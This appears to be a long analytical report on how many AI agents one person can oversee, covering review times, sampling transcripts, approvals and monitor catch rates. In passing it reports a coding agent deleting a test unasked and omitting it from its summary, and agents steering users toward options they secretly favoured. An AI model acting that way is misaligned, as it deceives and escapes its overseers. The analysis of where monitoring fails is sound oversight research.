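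Interaction time also tends to rise with the number of machines, because the user has to decide which one to help. If she takes them in turn, the one that most needs her may have to wait, just as a guard whose screen cycles through security cameras can miss an intruder. If she looks at all of them before choosing, she takes longer the more there are. If choosing adds half a minute for every agent she runs, the fan-out in the example falls from 5 to 3.9. Software could choose for her, but it might choose badly. Olsen and Goodrich imagine a system that ranks cameras by movement and, on a windy night, shows the guard only waving trees.

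They thought the biggest limit would probably be the effort of working out what is going on each time the user returns to a machine. Developers who use agents describe the same difficulty in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, which draws on interviews with 17 developers in July and August 2025, 12 of them at the researchers' own company. One wanted to make a very small change, such as altering a font size, but spent quite a while working out the code because an agent had written it. Developers also felt they had to review everything again after each correction, since the agent might have changed something else. Suppose the agent in the example spends two minutes on a correction and the user repeats her five-minute check. The agent has now worked for 22 minutes and the user for 10, so the fan-out is 3.2.

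The developers rarely watched agents at work. They mostly gave them small tasks and checked the finished result, partly because agents were hard to correct once they had gone wrong. One developer had to stop the agent, rewrite the instructions and start again. How closely they checked depended on the project. One read and approved every line of code for serious software, while another let agents "run wild" on a prototype. A single figure for each person would therefore be misleading, since the same person might handle twenty agents on a prototype but only two on a payment system. The study is small and more than a year old, and agents can now do longer tasks, but understanding someone else's code presumably still takes effort.

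### Forty-three cars per person

In driverless taxi fleets, one person already looks after many machines. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the company had about 70 remote-assistance staff on duty worldwide at any time in February for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per person. At 400,000 rides a week, the staff had less than two minutes for each ride, even if they were never idle.

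They can manage this because they answer questions from the cars instead of watching them. A car's driving system sends a question when it needs information, and it can reject the answer. Each person also covers fewer than 43 cars on the road, because the whole fleet is never out at once. The ratio may also have changed since February. Stumpf (2026), in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, puts the fleet at roughly 4,000 in October. If Waymo reached 20,000 cars and kept to 43 per person, it would need about 470 people on duty.

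We can't tell how close the staff are to their limit without knowing how often the cars need help. If each answer took 30 seconds, one person working without a break could look after 43 cars that each ran for 21 minutes between questions. But all seven companies investigated for *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, refused to disclose how often their cars need help. The companies assured the senator that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. The report casts doubt on this, citing a federal investigation that found a Waymo car had illegally passed a school bus after relying on wrong information from a remote assistant. The incident shows that a person's answer can mislead a car, but a single case can't establish how often staff make mistakes.

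The ratio of forty-three applies to answering questions, so it fits approval requests better than reviews of finished work. A car that stops and asks for help has already identified the problem, but the user of the coding agent that deleted a test without asking would have had to discover the problem themselves.

### Errors that look like finished work

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people find such problems. Each of 36 participants, who all knew at least the basics of the programming language Python, used a coding agent to write six short functions. The agent's code was correct for two of the functions, had an error that an automatic check caught for two, and had an error that the check missed for the other two. Participants knew that the check covered only basic functionality. They could read the code, run it with their own examples,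 edit it or question the agent.

They fixed only 28 of the 71 silent errors with a recorded outcome, or 39%. After 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at four or five out of five. In 65 of the 71 cases they did more than run the compulsory check, so most of the misses happened despite extra checking.

| What participants did | Cases out of 71 |
|---|---|
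| Made any additional check | 65 |
| Checked something specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence of the error | 35 |
| Recognised the error | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

They fixed two more errors without going through all these stages.

In one task, the code was supposed to keep a running total of a customer's bill, but it ignored refunds. Rerunning the task's example or asking the agent to check its work might not reveal this. Entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero, but a person has to think of refunds before running that test. In five cases across the study, participants had produced evidence of the error but didn't realise what it meant.

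People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they fixed the error and 5.8 on those in which they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into fixing the error after they found it, so the difference doesn't show that reviewers should take twice as long. Better-chosen checks may matter more than extra time. After participants saw how their first three solutions had done, the share of silent errors they fixed rose from 28% in those tasks to 51% in the other three. They made additional checks about as often as before, but more of the checks addressed what could go wrong in that particular task. Some of the improvement may have come from practice with the tasks. People at work seldom find out which errors they missed, so they may not improve in the same way unless their employers plant errors and tell them the results.

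An obvious failure also seemed to make people briefly more alert. They fixed 12 of 24 silent errors in tasks straight after one where the check had failed, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people were in the second group, so this is weak evidence. If it holds up, more reliable agents could make their remaining errors harder to catch, because reviewers would see fewer failures to keep them alert.

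These times give a rough idea of how many agents one person could check. If agents worked for 20 minutes on each task, a user who spent 10.8 minutes checking each result could keep about three agents going. At 5.8 minutes, she could keep four or five going. These estimates are generous for careful work, since the tasks were single short functions and the formula ignores waiting. On the other hand, the errors were deliberately hard to spot. The stakes were also low, and at least one participant admitted to making less effort because of that. The results are consistent with Davenport's guess that people can keep track of fewer than ten agents, but they can't confirm it.

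Longer transcripts would take more searching. Wang and colleagues had an AI model examine 95 failed runs of systems in which several agents worked together. In the typical run, the original mistake came 18% of the way through, but its effect became visible only after another two-thirds of the run. A reviewer who started from the bad result would have to work back through most of the transcript. In 72% of the runs, she could find evidence against the mistake that appeared before the failure, though in 88% of those cases no agent had acted on it.

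A programmer can at least run the code, but someone who asks an agent for a recommendation may have only the agent's account of the options. In the Anthropic trial described earlier, people chose the option 86% of the time when it was the one their agents secretly favoured. Spending longer on such a decision helps only if the person has evidence beyond what the agent selected.

### Disagreement about what counts as risky

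A reviewer of proposed actions also has to decide which ones are acceptable, and sensible reviewers will sometimes disagree. *Oversight Has a Capacity* measures disagreement over the 125 difficult actions from its simulation, which three reviewers sorted into safe ones, ones that needed approval and ones to block. It uses kappa, a score that discounts the agreement reviewers would reach by chance:

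kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. The three reviewers' kappa was 0.52. If they would have agreed 40% of the time by chance, they actually agreed about 71% of the time.

An AI model played all three reviewers, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance, so the 0.52 score is weak evidence of how far human reviewers would disagree. The cautious and strict reviewers agreed fairly well, at 0.71, while the pragmatic one agreed much less with either, at 0.42 and 0.47. The reviewers differed mainly in how much risk they would tolerate.

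Tolerance affects the number of agents per person because it determines the workload. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe, leaving 38 for someone to consider, while the cautious one called only 45 safe, leaving 80. If people divided in the same way, a team that adopted the pragmatic standard could run about twice as many agents with the same staff. It would also let through 42 more actions without anyone looking at them, and measuring reviewers' speed can't settle whether that would be wise.

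### What happened when output doubled

At work, people can't always choose to supervise fewer agents. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had asked them to use AI to double their pull requests within a year. Pull requests are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review. The average active developer made 21 a month before the announcement and 44 a month by April 2026, ten months after it.

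The total number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold, partly because the company had more active developers, but the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many pull requests on average, and the typical pull request had grown from 35 lines to 61.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
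| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated review | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer wrote about three reviews with comments a month throughout the period, while the number of changes they approved without comment roughly doubled. Because the company had more reviewers, the number of changes with a written comment still rose by about two-thirds, but the total number of changes tripled. A reviewer who approved a change without comment may have read it carefully and found nothing to say. But the changes had become longer, and it would be surprising if reviewers were reading twice as many just as carefully.

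The company didn't reverse a larger share of its changes afterwards. This is the best evidence that quick review can be good enough, and it comes from more than two years of real work rather than short laboratory tasks. Perhaps automated review caught what people no longer did, or perhaps much of the earlier human review had added little. But He and colleagues call the measure coarse, and like Anthropic's figure for reversed code, it misses faults that nobody notices. People wouldn't have reversed the silent errors in Dissanayake and colleagues' study on the day, since they thought the work was fine when they accepted it. The number of pull requests that fixed bugs at the company also grew faster than the total. The data can't show whether developers were repairing new AI-written code or clearing a backlog of old faults.

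Human review has also declined in public AI projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analysed pull requests from 224 organisations on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI, a share that stayed roughly the same from early 2024. For contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", the share fell from about 50% to below 30%. Their changes already received less review than others' before agents were in use, so only the later fall can be due to agents. Some fleet operators may check their own agents' work carefully, but the figures would not include this.

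These studies suggest that people can approve far more work than they can check closely. Dissanayake and colleagues found that most errors got through, but He and colleagues found no increase in the consequences they looked for. Both results could be right if most agent-written changes are sound and most missed errors do little harm. In that case a developer might reasonably supervise dozens of agents on ordinary code, but the same ratio would be rash where one missed error could do serious harm.

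### Stamina and practice

All of these ratios assume that a person can concentrate for as long as the agents run. A hypothetical reviewer who can work carefully for four hours a day might supervise five agents during those hours, but the agents would have to stop or run unchecked for the other 20.

Skill also makes a large difference. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, beginners fixed 17% of the silent errors, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the exact figures are uncertain. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. People apparently need to know how to do the work to check it well, and they stop practising it when they delegate.

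This is Bainbridge's irony of automation again. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* adds that experts can rely too much on AI when they work slightly outside their field, as when an experienced developer has an agent write in an unfamiliar programming language. Agents make it easy to take on such work, so a person may run the most agents on the projects she is least able to check.

Loss of practice could also cancel some of the gain from better agents. Suppose the agents in the first example improve until they can work alone for 40 minutes instead of 20. If their user has got out of practice and needs 10 minutes to understand each result instead of 5, her fan-out is 40 / 10 + 1, which is still five.

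## How longer and more autonomous tasks change the ratio

Better agents can work longer before they need a person's attention. This lengthens the neglect time in the fan-out formula, so one person can run more agents. But a longer run also produces more work for the person to review when the agent stops. The table shows how much the ratio depends on the length of that review, assuming that agents write 35 tokens a second and their user reads at an ordinary pace.

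| Length of run | Review | Agents per person | Agent time per minute of review | Share of the text she could read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 6 minutes | 11 | 10 minutes | 1.5% |
| 8 hours | 6 minutes | 81 | 80 minutes | 0.2% |
| 8 hours | 48 minutes | 11 | 10 minutes | 1.5% |
| 8 hours | 6 minutes every 2 hours | 21 | 20 minutes | 0.8% |

With 81 agents, she gives each hour of work an eighth of the attention it got before. If her reviews grow in proportion to the work, she can again oversee only 11 agents. But she still has to remind herself less often what each project is about, because she does 10 long reviews a day instead of 80 short ones.

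Checking every two hours means running fewer agents, but it can prevent a lot of wasted work. In the failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, the original mistake typically came 18% of the way through, which is about 86 minutes into an eight-hour run. If the person overseeing the agent notices the mistake at the two-hour check, about 34 minutes of work are wasted. If they find it only at the end, the waste is more than six and a half hours.

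### Why longer tasks may not help

The best-known measure of the length of tasks AI can do is the time horizon, which is how long skilled people take on tasks that a model completes at a given success rate. As *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR times professionals on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and has each model attempt every task six times. It then fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time people took. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%.

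Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives time horizons of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. In January, METR (2026) estimated that time horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023, or grown roughly sevenfold a year. At that pace, a 12-hour horizon in February would have grown to about 60 hours by December.

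The exact number of hours is uncertain, though. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because METR had few tasks that the model couldn't do. In May, when METR added a result for Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. A November update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, added much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially.

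A time horizon of 12 hours doesn't mean that an agent runs for 12 hours. METR says agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so neglect time is much shorter than the time horizon. Let T be the time a skilled person would need for a task, s the number of times faster the agent is, and r the time a careful review takes, as a share of T. The agent runs for T / s and the review takes r × T, so

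fan-out = (T / s) / (r × T) + 1 = 1 / (r × s) + 1

Task length doesn't change how many agents one person can oversee if review time grows in proportion to it. If agents work five times as fast as people and reviewing a task takes a tenth of the time a person would need to do it, one person can run three agents, whether each task would take a person an hour or a month. Faster agents lower the number because they finish sooner but leave the same amount to review. At ten times human speed, one person could run only two.

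Longer tasks therefore help only if r falls as they grow. If a review took 2% of the human time instead of 10%, she could run 11 agents at the original speed. Agents' failures are partly predictable, which might lower r. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks near the limit of its ability, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A user who learned which tasks belonged to which group could focus mostly on the mixed ones, but she would need to relearn this with each new model.

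### How long agents run alone

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) measured how long the company's coding agent worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median was 45 seconds. A user who takes 15 seconds to reply can keep four such agents going, and one who takes 45 seconds can keep only two. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th-percentile run length rose from about 25 minutes to more than 45 minutes, then declined somewhat. Even if every run lasted 45 minutes, a user who spent six minutes reviewing each one could keep only eight or nine agents going.

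Anthropic concluded that models could handle more autonomy than people gave them. It contrasted these run times with METR's estimate of nearly five hours for Opus 4.5, but warned that the two weren't directly comparable. The contrast is weaker than it looks because METR measures tasks by how long they take a person, and an agent five times as fast would finish a five-hour task in an hour. The longest runs are better evidence for Anthropic's conclusion, because they grew smoothly instead of jumping with each new model. Users seem to have been learning to leave the agent alone for longer, and perhaps trying harder projects.

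From August to December 2025, the average number of times Anthropic's own staff intervened per session also fell, from 5.4 to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. If sessions stayed the same length, the agent worked about 50% longer between interventions, so staff could have run more agents unless each intervention also took longer. Anthropic didn't measure how long interventions took.

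New users let the agent act without asking permission in about 20% of sessions, while people who have used it 750 times do so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupt it more, in 9% of its runs, compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic takes this as a sign that they are watching and stepping in when needed. That is plausible, though not every interruption means someone caught a mistake. About 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, while 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

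Among customers who build their own agents on Claude, people had some involvement in 87% of the actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on the most complex. Both figures are upper limits, because Anthropic's AI classifier sometimes labeled actions as having human involvement when they had none. Approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. People probably spend a smaller share of their time on longer tasks, but this doesn't mean that longer tasks need proportionally less review.

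### Tasks that still need help

An agent that gets stuck takes up far more of a person's time than one that finishes. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives OpenAI's estimates for its own research work:

| Time a person would need | Finished without help, March 2026 | Finished without help, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
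| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

This is fast progress, but it would change the number of agents per person less than one might expect. Suppose an agent works for an hour on each task. If it finishes alone, its user needs six minutes to review the result, and if it doesn't, she needs 30 minutes to help. At a success rate of 23%, she spends an average of 24.5 minutes per task and can run 3.5 agents. Doubling the success rate to 46% reduces her average to 19 minutes and lets her run 4.2 agents, a gain of less than one.

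Most of the gain comes when failures become rare. At a 90% success rate she could run eight agents, and at 100% she could run 11. She could also choose the work agents do best. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. At these rates, and with the same review times, she could run 6.4 agents on monitoring and 3.5 on writing that code.

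Human help also lets agents do longer tasks. In January, The Decoder, a technology news site, reported Anthropic's finding that Claude's success rate fell to 50% on tasks that would take a person about 3.5 hours. On Claude.ai, where users can correct Claude as they go, Anthropic estimated that the rate wouldn't fall that far until about 19 hours. Some of the difference may come from users bringing more suitable tasks to the chat or breaking them into parts. But if users' corrections explain much of it, companies have a commercial reason as well as a safety reason to keep people involved.

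### What the waiting means

People are still involved at Anthropic, where agents spend much of their time waiting for them. In *The Agent Workforce Kit*, Dominguez (2026) describes the 80% figure from the company's workforce study as the share of an interactive session that the agent spends waiting for a person to answer. The summary of Quiroz-Gutierrez's article instead describes it as the share of session delays caused by waiting for people, which could be less time. But Hochstein, who read the study, writes that agents wait longer than they work, so waiting takes up more than half the time under either interpretation.

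Agents may be waiting because people are off work, rather than because they are too busy. Someone who works 40 hours a week is away for 76% of the week. If Anthropic counts the time when employees leave sessions open overnight, agents could be idle nearly 80% of the time even if everyone answered promptly at work.

When an agent is waiting for an answer, its user controls when the work continues, but she may not know much about what the work contains. She can restart the agent without checking what it has done. When Anthropic looked at why its coding agent stopped to consult people, 35% of the stops were to offer a choice between approaches, 13% were to clarify a vague request, and only 11% were to get approval or confirmation. A user can choose between two approaches in seconds without looking at the code.

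Critics reply that, by Amdahl's law, so much waiting gives companies a reason to remove people. In a 100-minute session with 80 minutes of waiting, doubling the agent's speed saves 10 minutes, while halving the wait saves 40. The company can halve the wait cheaply by letting agents act without permission or having another agent answer their questions. But Hochstein points out that the workforce study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An idle agent costs little because it writes nothing, and its user may be doing something more useful. Companies have the strongest reason to remove people when somebody needs a particular result soon.

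Still, the critics seem right about the direction. Experienced users already turn off permission requests more often than beginners do, without any company ordering them to. People could set the pace today and still gradually give up that control by choosing more convenient settings.

### How much attention agents get

Anthropic's employees are leaving more agents to work alone, but they are also doing more "meta-work", which is Wilmers and colleagues' term for managing agents and building tools for them. Meta-work has more than doubled to 22% of interactive sessions, and Hochstein gives 29% for the infrastructure group. People write specifications for groups of agents and give agents performance reviews.

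This allows a very rough estimate of which row of the first table Anthropic resembles. Suppose the 22% of sessions took 22% of employees' working hours. In August, there were six hours of interactive agent time for every hour employees worked.

| Agents counted | Agent time per minute spent managing |
|---|---|
| Interactive agents, leaving out time spent waiting | 5 minutes |
| Interactive agents, including time spent waiting | 27 minutes |
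| All research and engineering agents | 164 minutes |

The last row uses the earlier estimate of 36 agent hours per employee hour, which includes agents that work on their own. For the agents they direct, employees seem closer to the person with 11 or 21 agents than to the one with 81. For all agents together, each minute of management covers about twice as much agent time as it does for the person with 81. Meta-work includes building tools and leaves out the checking people do in ordinary sessions, so the figures could be far off. But the gap between the first and last rows is so wide that people's attention has probably come much closer to keeping up with the agents they talk to than with the agents they don't.

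### Agents that start other agents

Most of the agents a person never talks to may exist because another agent started them. Suppose a user gives an agent a large task, and it divides the task among five sub-agents, each of which starts five more. That request puts 1 + 5 + 25 = 31 agents to work, and if each takes 50 actions, they take 1,550 in total. If each of the last 25 agents also started five more, the total would be 156 agents and 7,800 actions. If there were three levels but each agent in the first two started ten others instead of five, the total would be 111 agents and 5,550 actions.

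The user still sees one request and one report, so the whole group counts as a single agent in the fan-out formula. With one-hour tasks and six-minute reviews, she can direct 11 such groups, or 341 agents. Each review then allows less than 12 seconds per agent.

Sub-agents also make the length of an unattended run a poor measure of how much work was done. Anthropic notes that sub-agents shorten runs by letting more work happen at once. If 30 sub-agents worked throughout a 45-minute run, they would do more than 22 hours of work before the user saw anything. OpenAI reports that more of its researchers are running four or more agents at once, but it counts sub-agents, so a researcher who starts only one agent can reach four if that agent starts others.

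Problems can also go unreported as agents summarize their work for one another. If each agent mentions 90% of the problems it knows about, a problem at the bottom of the three levels has a 73% chance of reaching the user's report, because three summaries in a row have to include it. The coding agent that deleted a test left the deletion out of just one summary. The user could open the sub-agents' transcripts, but she would need some reason to pick the right one out of 31.

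The company that supplies the model may not be able to reconstruct the group either. Anthropic can follow a whole session in its own coding product, but when customers build agents on its models, it can't reliably tell which requests belong to the same piece of work. A reviewer at Anthropic could see many harmless steps without seeing their combined effect. Customers are better placed to record which requests belong together, if they choose to.

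### Work that is hard to judge

The number of agents also depends on whether anyone can tell good work from bad. A program can score METR's original tasks against clear criteria. In follow-up work, METR found that agents did substantially worse when it judged the overall quality of their results. For its November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met Epoch's standard for employees.

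These results come partly from how developers train models. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can quickly check the answer, as in mathematics and much of coding, and it's harder to apply where success is vague or takes a long time to confirm. People also find the first kind of work easier to review, so agents have improved fastest where review is easiest. As companies give agents more of the harder-to-check work, the average review may take a larger share of the time a person would have needed to do the work, even though the agents are better.

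An agent choosing what to research, for example, might spend eight hours reading papers and recommend one project out of twenty. No test can show that this was the best choice. The chosen project may take months to produce a result, and even a success wouldn't show whether another project would have done better. To judge the recommendation now, a reviewer has to look into the rejected projects herself.

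Anthropic similarly says that a programmer can run code to see whether it works, while checking an agent's output in law, medicine or finance may take significant effort and as much expertise as producing it. In the worst case, the review takes as long as doing the work, so r is 1. If agents are five times as fast as people, the fan-out is then 1.2, which means one person can keep only about one agent busy.

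That is too gloomy for most work, because people can often reject a bad result much faster than they could have produced a good one. METR's researchers presumably didn't need to design their own evaluations to see that the models' versions weren't useful. But accepting a result usually takes longer than rejecting it. As agents improve, reviewers will see fewer hopeless proposals and more that are nearly good enough, which may take the longest to judge. AI reviewers may also be less help with these if they still score arguments less well than people do.

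### When results are easy to check

A good automatic check can have the opposite effect. Suppose someone spends an hour writing a set of tests that agents can't change, and 100 agents then each attempt the task. The person has spent 36 seconds per agent, whether each agent works for an hour or a week. Proof checkers allow this for mathematics, and programmers moving software to a new system can do something similar by comparing the old program's output with the new one's. The tests have to be written carefully, because any gap in them affects all 100 attempts.

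Work that divides into independent pieces is easier to review. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because many people could do them separately. Because the problems are independent, a reviewer can also check a random sample of the answers and estimate how many of the others are wrong. Sampling is less reliable for one long software project, where a bad early decision may affect everything after it even though a random sample of later steps might look fine. An agent that spends eight hours converting 500 unrelated files may therefore need less of a reviewer's time than one that spends an hour planning a new product.

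As with the Navier–Stokes proof, none of these checks covers what an agent did while producing the result. People may be able to check the result of an eight-hour run as quickly as the result of a one-hour run, but the longer run contains eight times as many actions if the agent acts at the same rate.

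## What share of actions people would need to examine

A long run contains too many actions for anyone to read them all, so a company has to choose which ones people see. How many they need to see depends on the purpose. A few thousand randomly chosen transcripts can be enough to estimate how often agents cause problems across millions. Stopping an irreversible action is much harder, because someone has to review that action before the agent takes it.

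### What a random sample can show

If a share p of all transcripts contain a problem and a reviewer reads n of them at random, then

chance of seeing at least one problem = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Here 1 − p is the chance that one transcript has no problem, and (1 − p)ⁿ is the chance that all n have none. Someone who reads 50 transcripts has about a 40% chance of seeing at least one problem if one transcript in a hundred has one, and about a 5% chance if one in a thousand does.

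The same formula gives the most that a clean sample can prove. Fifty clean transcripts don't show that the rate of problems is zero, but they make a high rate implausible. The usual limit, at 95% confidence, is the rate at which a clean sample would turn up only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the limit is

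p ≈ 3 / n

Fifty clean transcripts therefore show only that the rate is probably below 6%. The next table applies the formula to a company whose agents produce 50 million transcripts a week, the lower estimate for Anthropic.

| Clean transcripts read at random | Highest plausible rate | Problem transcripts there could be among 50 million | Time to read them at 50 a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6% | 3 million | 1 week |
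| 3,000 | 0.1% | 50,000 | 14 months |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 500 | 115 years |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 50 | 1,154 years |

The formula doesn't include the total number of transcripts, so reviewing 3,000 and finding no problems puts the upper limit on the rate at 0.1% whether agents produced 100,000 or 100 million. A company can therefore estimate a rate well even if people review a very small share of transcripts.

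Coverage matters again if the company cares about the number of problems, because the same rate produces ten times as many when agents do ten times as much. To be confident that there are no more than K problem transcripts, it has to read

share of transcripts = 3 / K

and find them all clean. A company that could accept 100 problem transcripts a week would have to read 3% of everything, however many agents it ran. With 50 million transcripts a week, that would take 12,500 reviewers at 120 transcripts each.

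These figures hold only if the reader notices every problem. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, people fixed only 39% of the silent errors. If reviewers did no better, 50 apparently clean transcripts would put the limit at 15% instead of 6%. Rates can also change whenever a company starts using a new model. Someone who read 50 random transcripts a week from a model in use for three months would read 650, enough for a limit of about 0.5%.

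### Why flagged transcripts give no such limit

AI picks the 50 or so transcripts that people at Anthropic read each week as the most worrying, so they are not a random sample. Even if all 50 were clean, nobody could conclude that the rate of problems was below 6%, or below any other number.

If 1,000 of the week's transcripts contained a serious problem and the monitors flagged only 100 of them, people would learn nothing about the other 900, which would never enter the queue. This would be true whether people found a problem in every transcript they read or, because the ranking was poor, in none. A week in which they found no problems could mean that the agents behaved well or that the monitors were set to detect the wrong things.

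A company could learn more by replacing a few of the flagged transcripts it reviews with random ones. If Anthropic's reviewers chose 10 of their 50 weekly transcripts at random, they would read 520 random ones a year. If all 520 were clean, the upper limit on the share with problems would be about 0.6%. The reviewers could also draw the random transcripts from the work where a problem would matter most, such as changes to training code. The limit would then apply only to that work, but the results would probably be more useful to the company.

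Chan and colleagues propose something similar for the output of AI research. Companies would take random samples of code changes, analyses of experiments and logs of how agents monitored training runs. For each item, they would record whether a person reviewed it, how much AI helped with the review, and which defects were found and when. Comparing reviewed with unreviewed outputs could show how much review helps. But companies presumably review their riskiest work most closely, so the reviewed outputs might have had more defects to begin with, unless companies chose at random which outputs to review. Defects are also harder to define in a scientific analysis than in code, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge.

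### Approving what can't be undone

People can estimate a rate from a sample of transcripts because the ones they read represent the ones they don't. But to catch an email that an agent is about to send to the wrong person, they have to check that particular email. If they review a random 1% of actions in advance, they have a 1% chance of seeing it in time. For a 95% chance, they would have to review 95% of all actions.

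Under review by consequence, people check only the actions that would be hard to undo, whether or not they look suspicious, which avoids most of this work. If one action in 10,000 is hard to undo, people would have 100,000 to approve out of every billion. Anthropic's agents would take about a billion actions a week if each of their 50 million weekly transcripts contained 20 actions.

At one minute per approval, 100,000 approvals a week would occupy 56 reviewers for 30 hours each. At 15 minutes per approval, they would occupy 833. If a reviewer's attention starts to fail after 50 cases a day, as the simulation in *Oversight Has a Capacity* assumed, the company would need at least 400 reviewers, however quickly they worked. Users could share the load instead. Among 3,500 employees, it would be about six approvals per person per working day, which seems bearable, but users want their tasks finished,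 and agents working at night would have to wait until morning.

The figure of one in 10,000 is an assumption, and the workload rises or falls with it. A company can lower the share by making more actions reversible, for example by keeping backups or holding outgoing emails for an hour. If such measures made nine in ten of the 100,000 actions reversible, people would need to approve the other 10,000. This probably costs less than hiring. It works less well for actions that affect other organisations, since *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns that failures between organisations' agents can fall outside any one organisation's controls.

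Somebody also has to identify which actions need approval, and even a small error rate can create many needless requests. If an AI classifier wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless actions, people would receive 10 million needless requests along with the 100,000 that matter. To keep the total at 200,000, it could wrongly flag only one in 10,000 harmless actions. Fixed permissions are more predictable, because they can block certain tools from running until a person approves. Chan and colleagues suggest that each company keep a list of what agents may do and how much human review each action needs, including actions such as changing production code, starting training runs and opening sensitive data. They warn that the list may not match what happens in practice if staff grant exceptions easily or approve requests without looking.

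Review by consequence also misses harm that builds up from reversible steps. The coding agent's deleted test became a serious loss only because nobody knew about it. The test was easy to restore, so this kind of review would never have sent the deletion to a person.

The largest decisions, such as whether to release a model, are few enough for people to spend days on each, but it is hard to make sure that people really decide. Chan and colleagues would ask staff at each such decision whether AI had proposed the options and whether people had adopted its recommendation largely unchanged. Pistillo and colleagues would occasionally slip in flawed proposals and record how often people reject them. This second test seems better, because staff may not realise how much an agent has influenced them, or may not want to admit it.

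### The chance of catching a bad action

Under oversight by exception, a bad action has to pass through three stages before a person catches it. A monitor has to flag it, someone has to read the flag, and the reader has to recognise the problem:

chance of catching it = share flagged × share of those flags read × share recognised by the reader

Suppose monitors flag 90% of bad actions, people review 10% of those flags, and reviewers recognise 80% of the bad actions they review. People then catch 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 7.2% of bad actions.

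| Change | Flagged | Read | Recognised | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 10% | 80% | 7.2% |
| Monitors flag every bad action | 100% | 10% | 80% | 8% |
| Readers recognise every problem | 90% | 10% | 100% | 9% |
| People read five times as many flags | 90% | 50% | 80% | 36% |
| People read every flag | 90% | 100% | 80% | 72% |

The result can't be higher than the lowest of the three shares. With a perfect monitor, the company in this example would catch less than one additional bad action in a hundred. If its monitor instead flagged only 20% of bad actions, the company would catch at most 20%, even if people read every flag.

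The middle share covers only flags on bad actions, so it depends on how flags are ranked as well as how many of them people read. People at Anthropic read about one flag in 2,000. If they picked flags at random, they would catch at most 0.05% of bad actions. But if 20 of a week's flags were serious and the ranking put 18 of them among the 50 that people read, the middle share would be 90%. Outsiders can't tell from the number of transcripts read which case is closer to the truth, so "one in a million" is weak evidence about how many serious problems people catch.

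An average catch rate can also hide poor performance on the cases that matter most. In a hypothetical set of 100 bad actions, 50 are obvious and 50 are subtle, and there are enough reviewers to read every flag. Monitors and reviewers catch all the obvious actions, but monitors flag only 40% of the subtle ones, and reviewers recognise only 40% of those flagged. Reviewers then catch 58 of the 100 actions overall, but only 8 of the 50 subtle ones. Shared blind spots could lower that number further.

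People are more likely to catch a bad action if an agent repeats it. If they have an independent 7.2% chance of catching it each time, and the agent does it ten times, they have a 53% chance of catching it at least once. One catch may be enough for the company to correct the behaviour everywhere. Oversight by exception is therefore better suited to finding repeated bad behaviour than to stopping a single disaster. But if the monitors never flag the behaviour, the chances aren't independent, and people will miss it every time.

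### Backlogs and delays

Catching a bad action helps only if people do it in time. The earlier example of an incident that produces 5,000 flags, which would take 100 weeks to clear at 50 a week, leaves out the ordinary flags that keep arriving:

weeks to clear = backlog / (flags read per week − new flags per week)

If people read 50 flagged transcripts a week and 50 new ones arrive, they never clear the backlog of 5,000. Reading 100 a week would clear it in 100 weeks. Clearing it in one week would mean reading 5,050, which would take about 42 reviewers reading 120 each. Reading the 5,000 in a single eight-hour day would take about 157 people reading four an hour. Anthropic has enough staff to do this once, though most of them would presumably be new to the work.

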